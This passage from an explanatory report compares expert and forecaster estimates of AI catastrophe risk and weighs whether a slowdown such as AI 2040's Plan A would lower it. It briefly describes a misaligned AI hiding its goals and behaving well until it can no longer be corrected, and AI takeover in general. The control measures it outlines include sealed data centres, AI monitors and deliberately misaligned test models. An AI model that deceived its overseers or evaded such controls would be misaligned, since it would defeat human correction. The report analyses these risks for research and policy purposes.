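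That last possibility is the basis of an argument for faster AI progress, since humanity would then face one dangerous step instead of several. McAleese objects that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would prefer to change the order of arrival by slowing the other dangerous technologies.

Bostrom describes a general rule from a 2021 model by Binder, that it is best to stop waiting when the yearly proportional improvement in safety equals the yearly risk from everything else. With McAleese's inputs, a year of research raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%. The yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe is below 0.1%, so waiting is better under this rule.

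If the other risks include ordinary death, and success would bring the extremely long lives that Bostrom considers possible, the same inputs instead favour building superintelligence at once. Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, so roughly 2.5% of them die each year. That is more than the 2% gained from research.

The arrival-date forecasts cover only *A* in McAleese's formula. A forecaster who is sure that AI risk falls with time still needs a view about *B* before concluding that later AGI would make humanity safer overall.

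### What an arrival date reveals about the world

Forecasters can treat an arrival date as evidence about the world, just as LEAP's experts could with their scenarios. AGI arriving in 2028 might mean that a sudden breakthrough had caught everyone unprepared, or that a race between companies or countries had led developers to neglect safety. Either could make early AGI dangerous for reasons that a later date would not fix.

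For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 60% if AGI comes from a sudden breakthrough and 20% if it comes from gradual progress, whatever the date. She also thinks a breakthrough would account for three-quarters of early arrivals but only a quarter of late ones. Her forecast is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% for an early arrival and 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% for a late one. The late forecast is 20 points lower, even though she believes that a later date does not itself reduce the risk.

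The reason for a late arrival can also raise the estimated risk. Kokotajlo commented that his risk estimates for the last two periods were higher than he had expected. In 2022 he thought AGI would probably come soon, so to imagine it arriving in 2042 he had to imagine what had delayed it. One of his examples was a frightening accident in 2025, followed by a successful ban that lasted 15 years until North Korea built AGI anyway. By then AGI would be cheaper to build and the final advance would be faster, so he considered that future more dangerous than one in which AGI had simply proved difficult.

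Unusually, the delay in his example is deliberate, which makes it closer to what advocates of slowing AI propose. But his 50% for a late arrival covers both futures like this and ones in which nobody intervened, and he said he was very unsure of that figure. To learn what he thinks a ban would do, one would have to ask him about it directly.

People may also mean different things by the date AGI arrives. One reader asked Lifland which definition of AGI he was using, and the thread never settled the question. Lifland told another reader that the first misaligned AGI might not be capable enough to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if AGI is defined loosely. A forecaster with a loose definition could expect AGI in 2028 and dangerous systems 20 years later, which would leave plenty of time for safety research even if AGI arrived early.

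Each participant compared different arrival dates in their own forecasts, so these results don't depend on whether people who expect AGI sooner are also more worried.

### A question that nobody may live to see settled

Metaculus will not settle its question until January 2125, so its forecasters face the same slow feedback that the 2022 tournament tried to get around with reciprocal scoring. Dickens cites a forum user, Linch, who complained that Metaculus users have no incentive to do well on existential questions and get almost no useful feedback. According to Linch, some people have joked about deliberately forecasting low, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival will not be around to lose points. Linch also thought that one of his comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%.

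If forecasters did report lower risks than they believed, the gap between their estimates for early and late arrival would shrink too. Halving every estimate, for example, would turn a drop from 56% to 32% into one from 28% to 16%, cutting the apparent benefit of a later arrival from 24 percentage points to 12.

Better incentives also could not make the slope testable, because AGI can arrive for the first time in only one of the periods, so at most one of the forecasts can ever be compared with what happened. The period before 2025 passed without AGI, so nobody will ever learn whether 50% was a good forecast for it. If AGI arrives in the 2030s and goes well, that will be slight evidence against a high forecast for the 2030s, but it will not show how AGI would have gone in the 2050s.

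## What AI safety specialists expect from more time

AI safety specialists give higher estimates of catastrophic risk than most other forecasters, and many want advanced AI to arrive later. A few have estimated how much the risk would fall if governments or companies deliberately gained extra time and used it for safety work. In the most detailed set of estimates, the chance that AI systems seize control from humans is 75% in a race at nearly full speed and 28% under an international slowdown, though the two scenarios differ in much more than time.

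### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed the attendees, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median attendee gave a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

That median is five times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for a similar outcome caused by AI. But the summit question covered every cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of disasters such as nuclear war. Respondents also disagreed about what losing power means. One would not count a future in which AI ran the world but human preferences still shaped it as a loss of power.

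The organisers also asked when respondents expected AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk (correlation −0.25).

The correlation between specialists' AGI timelines and their risk estimates doesn't show that they think a later AGI would be safer. It compares different people, whereas the effect of delay is the difference between two forecasts by the same person. Suppose Fay expects AGI in 2030 and Gus expects it in 2036. The survey records Fay's risk estimate for 2030 and Gus's for 2036, but not how risky either thinks AGI would be if it came in the other year.

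| | Risk if AGI comes in 2030 | Risk if AGI comes in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | **50%** | 50% |
| Gus | 15% | **15%** |

The bold numbers fall as the date gets later, yet neither Fay nor Gus thinks the date affects the risk. Fay may be more impressed by AI than Gus is, and so expect it to arrive sooner and be more dangerous. The survey could also fail to show a strong belief that delay reduces risk. If Fay's risk estimate fell from 50% to 20% with the later date, and Gus's from 80% to 50%, the survey would record 50% for both and find no correlation, although each expects six more years to remove 30 percentage points of risk.

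The correlation is also weak. Expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and if the two were unrelated, about one in 18 surveys of 59 people would still show a correlation at least this strong. Half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, so there was little variation in dates to compare.

One critic argued that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, gave them memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety.

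An organiser accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Many attendees had considered these questions long before the event, and many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. Attendees' votes, not the organisers, soon decided which memos were most prominent. After the survey, the organiser also thought that respondents held a wide range of views.

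Another participant in the discussion replied that several camps within AI safety don't fit the cluster, including campaigners for a pause, researchers who think present methods are hopeless, and people around Anthropic who are more comfortable with racing. These camps disagree about pace, so it is hard to guess which way inviting a broader group would have shifted the answers to a question about delay.

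The survey did not include such a question. The closest one was about which areas most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States were among the most popular choices, while only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research. Respondents may have thought the field's main problem was getting institutions to act, or just that technical research already had plenty of resources.

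### A forum poll on slowing AI

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many AI safety specialists write, hosted a more direct poll on the pace of AI progress in August 2025. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) listed 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI, and received 39 votes.

| Position | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
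| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US company | 5% |

About three in five voters wanted some kind of pause or a permanent stop. However, each vote is worth 2.6 percentage points, so the 13% is five people, and visitors to the page chose whether to vote.

The positions also do not form a neat scale. A pause in response to mass unemployment was closer to the "stop" end than a pause after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. One participant voted for moderate regulation, then noticed that several conditional pauses further along also sounded reasonable.

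In a comment, Denkenberger weighs AI against other dangers, much as McAleese does. If AI built now carried a 10% existential risk and other dangers added 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI below 9%. Denkenberger also worried that a pause might become permanent. Voters who agree on both points could still vote differently if they disagree about how much safer AI would become in ten years, and the poll did not ask about that.

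### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's October 2025 framework includes risk estimates for different amounts of lead time. It lists five plans for preventing misaligned AI from taking over, ordered from most to least political support.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
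| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He later co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which uses a similar set of letters for its plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an explainer that draws on the document's supplements, reports that Greenblatt then gave estimates of about 20% for Plan C and 45% for Plan D.

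These estimates don't isolate the value of extra time, because the plans differ in other ways too. Going from Plan D to Plan C adds at most nine months of lead time and lowers the risk by about 25 points, while going from Plan C to Plan A adds more than nine years and lowers it by only about 13. This may be partly because the most useful safety work comes first. But under Plan C the company's leaders have also decided to take the danger seriously, whereas under Plan D a few employees have to get what useful safety research they can from the company's AI, using a limited share of the company's computing power.

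The 68-point gap between Plans A and E likewise reflects effort and cooperation as well as time. To isolate the effect of time, Greenblatt would have to estimate the risk when a company has nine months and wastes them, or when governments make an enormous effort without slowing AI progress.

Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on making Plans C and D go better, and that AI companies' staff and leaders have a critical part to play. A ten-year slowdown can have the lowest risk but be too unlikely to be the best thing for an individual to work on.

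### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029. They track down the world's AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and stop training new models until they can verify that neither side is cheating. Training resumes in 2030, but companies have to publish nearly all of their AI research. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the two countries halt further progress while researchers work on alignment. In 2040 they allow a careful advance towards superintelligence.

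In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo said he expects the extra time to help mainly because some failures are invisible. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would correct it, and behave well until they no longer could. Developers therefore cannot simply release a model, see what goes wrong and fix it, as they would with ordinary software.

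He also expects developers to need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to retrain a model with a different design, all of which adds time. A safe AI may also take more computing power to train than an unsafe one of equal ability. A company going at full speed can't stop, retrain or use the extra computing power.

Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He is more hopeful about a decade in which developers first build trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability. He finds it plausible that a billion of them, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could solve alignment in a few years.

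So Plan A depends on AI systems that are good enough to do the research but not yet dangerous enough to escape. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes how this might work. The AIs would run in sealed data centres with outgoing connections so slow that smuggling a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report suspicious behaviour to humans. Developers would also deliberately create some misaligned AIs to test the defences. The pause comes at the level of human experts because these measures aren't expected to contain a superintelligence.

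### How much of the benefit comes from time

In a supplement, Eli Lifland, who started the 2022 forecasting thread, compared Plan A with the alternatives. Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, assume that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. The middle column gives the time between AI that automates programming and AI that could take over.

| Plan | Time | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
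| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and use the lead for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 1.5 years | 55% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 1 year | 75% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

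Extra time cannot explain why Plan C's risk is 15 points lower than Plan D's, because Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer. Plan B lasts up to a year and a half longer than Plan C+, but its risk is only 5 points lower.

Plan A also involves far more safety work per year. It lasts six times as long as Plan D, but Lifland expects 5,000 times as much work by safety researchers (a million person-years instead of 200) and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. By these estimates, a slowdown without additional safety work would lack most of what Plan A is supposed to provide.

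One of Plan A's authors has made estimates that come closer to isolating the effect of extra time. He gives a 95% chance of a great future if the world carries out a ten-year Plan A well, and 20% if it does not slow down. He gives 50% for a cruder ten-year slowdown in which governments cap everyone's computing power, including for safety research. By his estimates, then, ten years of slower progress alone adds 30 percentage points, and using those years well adds another 45. He warns that a slowdown that is badly run or comes too early could make things worse overall.

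His 95% is far above Lifland's 42% for a great future under Plan A, probably mainly because Lifland averages over good and bad attempts, including ones in which the deal fails. A "great future" also requires more than avoiding AI takeover, since a small group of people could use obedient AI to seize power.

The authors disagree most about what happens without a slowdown. Their estimates of takeover risk range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo) under Plan D, but only from 19% to 30% under Plan A. Those who think racing is more dangerous therefore expect a larger benefit from slowing down, even though they all expect similar risk with a slowdown.

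Even 19% is well above the 7% that Greenblatt gave his own Plan A in 2025. The earlier figure was for a world with strong cooperation and ten years of lead time already secured, while the newer ones include attempts that go wrong. Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours. This is below 19%, perhaps because he does not count every AI takeover as a total catastrophe.

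The authors give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. Each considers Plan D the most likely path, with a 25% to 50% chance. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve alignment in time.

### Why extra years might achieve little

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment since long before the current AI boom. He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes Soares calling Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, though Soares doubts it would work as written.

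Soares expects humans working with AI systems on alignment to "converge on wrong answers". He thinks the correct answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with modern methods, and he thinks people would continue rather than accept it. In his view, the best hope for Plan A is that it produces evidence frightening enough to make world leaders stop AI development altogether.

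Soares expects many futures to end in catastrophe at either pace if slowing down only adds ten years of the same kind of research. thezvi describes this objection as a shortage of "worlds where this turns losses into wins". A much longer halt could still prevent catastrophe in some of those futures, and Soares thinks a full shutdown "has a shot".

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement was more pessimistic, giving a 98% probability of extinction or the loss of any real human control if the major companies keep advancing roughly as they have so far. The commenter feared above all that somebody would discover and publish a way to train superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspecting giant data centres useless. They therefore wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish it.

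The authors replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow the discovery of better algorithms. They added that limiting what researchers may say would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. The commenter wanted delay because any extra time allows for some unforeseen rescue, but did not expect regulated progress to provide much extra time.

Others would use a long halt to make people smarter, through genetics or technology connected to the brain. Another commenter suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. On that view, smarter future researchers would help more than another decade for today's researchers.

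One author answered that raising intelligence across the whole population would probably take more than 30 years, and very likely more than 60. If only a few people were enhanced, some of them might use their abilities to build superintelligence faster.

These critics mostly prefer what *AI 2040* calls Plan S, an indefinite international halt. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but doesn't recommend it. Hamamoto gives two reasons. The first is that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. The second is that researchers who could study only frozen models would have made less progress on safety by the time the race resumed.

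Specialists disagree about how much extra time would help, largely because they disagree about whether AI can help solve alignment before it becomes dangerous. Someone who thinks it can should expect ten well-managed years to help a lot. Those who disagree would prefer several decades without stronger AI, which would depend on an agreement lasting that long.

### How delay could raise the risk

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought worries about what would happen if Plan A's deal to slow AI collapsed. The world would have kept building chips during the slowdown, partly because extra computing power lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs. Davidson compares those chips to flammable structures that people build while holding back a fire.

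He starts from the AI Futures Project's figures. In the scenario, the world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would be 5² = 25 times faster than without the deal, and one in 2040 would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

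More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to start one. Each might fear that another was about to, and decide to go first.

Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. The last column below assumes a 50% chance that the deal holds, which matches one Plan A author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously deteriorating within ten years. The other numbers are invented.

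| Risk of catastrophe | No deal | Deal holds | Deal breaks down | Deal overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 20% | 90% | 55% |

Both forecasters expect a broken deal to be worse than no deal. But the pessimist already puts the risk so high that a broken deal would add little to it, so attempting the deal lowers the risk by 25 points in the pessimist's estimate and raises it by 6 in the optimist's. Davidson makes the same point with more extreme cases. Speeding up an intelligence explosion hardly matters if it is already 99% likely to kill everyone, but the extra chips could make things much worse if there would have been no explosion and the risk was only 10%.

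The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country broke the deal, both would lose the chips they had added.

Davidson doubts that a country would strike a rival for cheating, knowing it would lose its own data centres in return. Nuclear deterrence works when nobody strikes, but here one side has to strike after the other cheats. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. If an intelligence explosion takes only days, leaders who deliberate for a few days might be too late.

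Davidson also raises the problem of rivals catching up. Before the deal, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. By 2040 it has less than twice as much, and China can read all the published research. If the deal then failed, China would be much better placed to win a race, and he thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator.

Davidson nevertheless says he is sympathetic to Plan A and thinks it would reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese domination. He would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that turned out to be unsafe, governments could still add chips later, whereas getting them to destroy valuable data centres would be much harder. But software improvements can leak to secret projects and may produce AI whose reasoning is harder to read.

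Alexander sees dangers in moving too slowly, even if the deal starts well. The New START treaty and its predecessor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, until New START expired in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of the world's chips might need a little over a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. As technology improves, training dangerous AI may eventually take no more hardware than a university owns, and then inspectors could not find every project. He therefore recommends limiting the delay rather than avoiding it, and finishing the work within a decade or two.

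Séb Krier, another critic, objected that the plan settles too much in advance and leaves little room for necessary trial and error. If people learn to make AI safe mainly by using it and correcting mistakes, a tightly managed slowdown could deprive them of useful experience. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the plan proposes the exact opposite, and calls Davidson's criticism constructive.

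### People who see little danger at any pace

The details of a slowdown hardly matter to some critics because they reject the danger it is meant to address. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. In a reaction that thezvi quotes, he describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like himself who do not. He says each side struggles to believe that the other is serious.

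Lee's objection would still apply if superintelligence arrived next year, whereas others object only because they think it is a long way off.

Matthew Barnett, who favoured speed more than any other voter in Denkenberger's poll when he commented, also said his view depended on timing. He thinks the AI systems of 2025 were no more dangerous than smartphones and needed no special regulation. As AI agents improve, he would make their developers liable for harm and give the AIs rights to own property and make contracts. He saw no obvious policy for slowing AI that he would support, and he worried that such policies would hold back AI's benefits.

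Supporters of Plan A accept some of this reasoning. thezvi, who wants people to take the plan seriously without endorsing it as written, says that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. Alexander concedes that if the 2040s bring only a few clever AI products, he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much.

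## How accurate these forecasters have been, and how much wording moves their answers

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the 2022 risk tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI advances that happened by mid-2025, and experts gave 24.6%. These results are some evidence of how well each group forecasts AI progress, but much weaker evidence of how well it forecasts catastrophe.

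### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI advances that later happened. Three were scores on the language model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

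| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

How far this favours the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1-in-500 chance of all four happening and the superforecasters' about a 1-in-32,000 chance, a ratio of about 65. But the same improvements in language models probably drove all four, so each group may have made one mistake that is counted four times. If the outcomes were linked as tightly as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a ratio of less than 4.

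The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. The climate experts and the AI experts were largely different people, but both predicted faster progress than superforecasters did, and only the AI experts turned out to be right.

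Across all 38 settled questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports using medians, as most of these studies do. But a median can't correct an error most forecasters share, and most of them underestimated AI progress.

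The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test because 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, measure a person's skill only roughly, which can hide a modest relationship. Still, the views of the tournament's best short-term forecasters have not helped settle the argument about AI risk so far.

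More of its questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Which groups have erred most since

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In his view, a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever those leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

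Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts he scored are his own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
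| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two measures, so the typical panellist missed by even more. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

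Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and several of them measure much the same thing. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. So forecasters mainly underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it.

Some people who follow AI closely did much better. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research (a forecast of 1.1 against a result of 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts) but too high on a software test (88% against 80.9%). They were also badly wrong about revenue, expecting three AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion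 a year when the total was $30.4 billion.

Three-quarters of these forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their good results on benchmarks don't clearly support that view, because Epoch AI did not report whether the more worried forecasters scored better. Those who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

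The specialists most worried about AI have sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

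### Dates for AGI

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had moved its AGI dates earlier in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. In the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. A 13-year change in one year suggests that researchers did not hold the earlier date firmly.

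The LEAP panel gave its own dates for AGI in a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

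Despite the title, the institute gives no earlier AGI dates from the panel, so the survey doesn't show whether the dates moved. It does show a rise in the expected impact of AI by 2040, which panellists had also rated in the summer of 2025. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

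These revisions are small for a period with so many surprises, and another surprise came while the same survey was open. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed METR had measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

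All of these comparisons use AI that the public can see. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR said a true figure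 near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

METR tentatively guesses that AI's own contribution to research explains about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

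Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks researchers' work must have sped up far more than model progress has. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so for AI to double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now work ten times as fast.

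The acceleration also surprised specialists. METR's team had not expected it, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Ryan Greenblatt, whose risk estimates for different lead times are among the most detailed, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What the errors mean for older surveys

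People who estimated the risk from AI in 2022 or 2023 combined how fast they expected AI to progress with how dangerous they thought it would be at that speed. Later events have mostly tested their expectations about speed.

The hypothetical superforecaster from earlier sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, a 12% risk of catastrophe if it happens and a 1% risk otherwise, so her overall forecast is 2.1%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, her overall forecast becomes 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 1% = 6.5%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous either pace would be. By her estimates, the risk contributed by rapid progress, which is the most that slowing AI could remove, rises from 1.2 percentage points to 6. An old forecast of overall risk can therefore become badly out of date even if the conditional forecasts behind it are no less accurate than before.

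Some forecasters would change their estimates less. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament still put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.5% or less when they assumed very rapid change.

Years of surprising AI progress without a catastrophe are only slightly reassuring, because nearly everyone, including the most worried, expected none by now. Even the tournament's AI experts gave only a 0.35% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030.

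Later progress cannot prove the 2023 survey's results on preferred pace wrong, because they are preferences rather than forecasts. But keeping to the "current speed" of 2023 would now mean slowing down.

The same problem affects the slow scenario in LEAP's 2026 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute says that asking about scenarios allowed it "to partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". The slow scenario is the baseline for that additional risk. By the autumn, AI had already surpassed it in mathematics and software, though perhaps not in robotics, so it is a poor stand-in for what would happen if nobody intervened. A government considering a slowdown in late 2026 would be choosing between the present pace and a slower one that might still be faster than the slow scenario. If so, the forecast 8-point gap between slow and rapid progress covers a larger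 change of pace than the government could bring about.

### The wording experiment

The wording of a question can greatly change a forecaster's estimate of risk, however well the forecaster understands AI. In the full report on the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some answered in percentages. Others saw examples of rare events and their probabilities, then answered in odds, as "1 in" some number. The two groups' typical answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, roughly equivalent to the gap between 2% and 1 in 50 million.

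Neither version is obviously right. Someone who thinks of percentages as whole numbers will treat 1% as the smallest possible answer, even for something they consider almost impossible. The odds format makes small numbers easy to write, but a list of rare events may also lead people to think that extinction belongs among them. The experiment does show that many of these people had no particular number in mind before they saw the question.

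Question wording probably affects the answers of specialists and superforecasters less. Superforecasters in the tournament gave tiny probabilities even when asked for percentages, putting the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. LEAP's experts also had to explain their answers in writing. Yet their medians for catastrophe by 2100 were 2%, 5% and 10%, the kind of round numbers people give when they have only a rough idea.

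### Does comparing two scenarios remove the problem?

The estimated effect of a slower pace is the difference between two forecasts. If the wording shifts both forecasts in the same direction, part of the error should cancel out. How much cancels depends on the kind of shift, as the table shows. The first row gives the LEAP experts' medians for catastrophe by 2100, and the other rows are invented.

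| | Slow | Rapid | Rapid ÷ slow | Rapid − slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |
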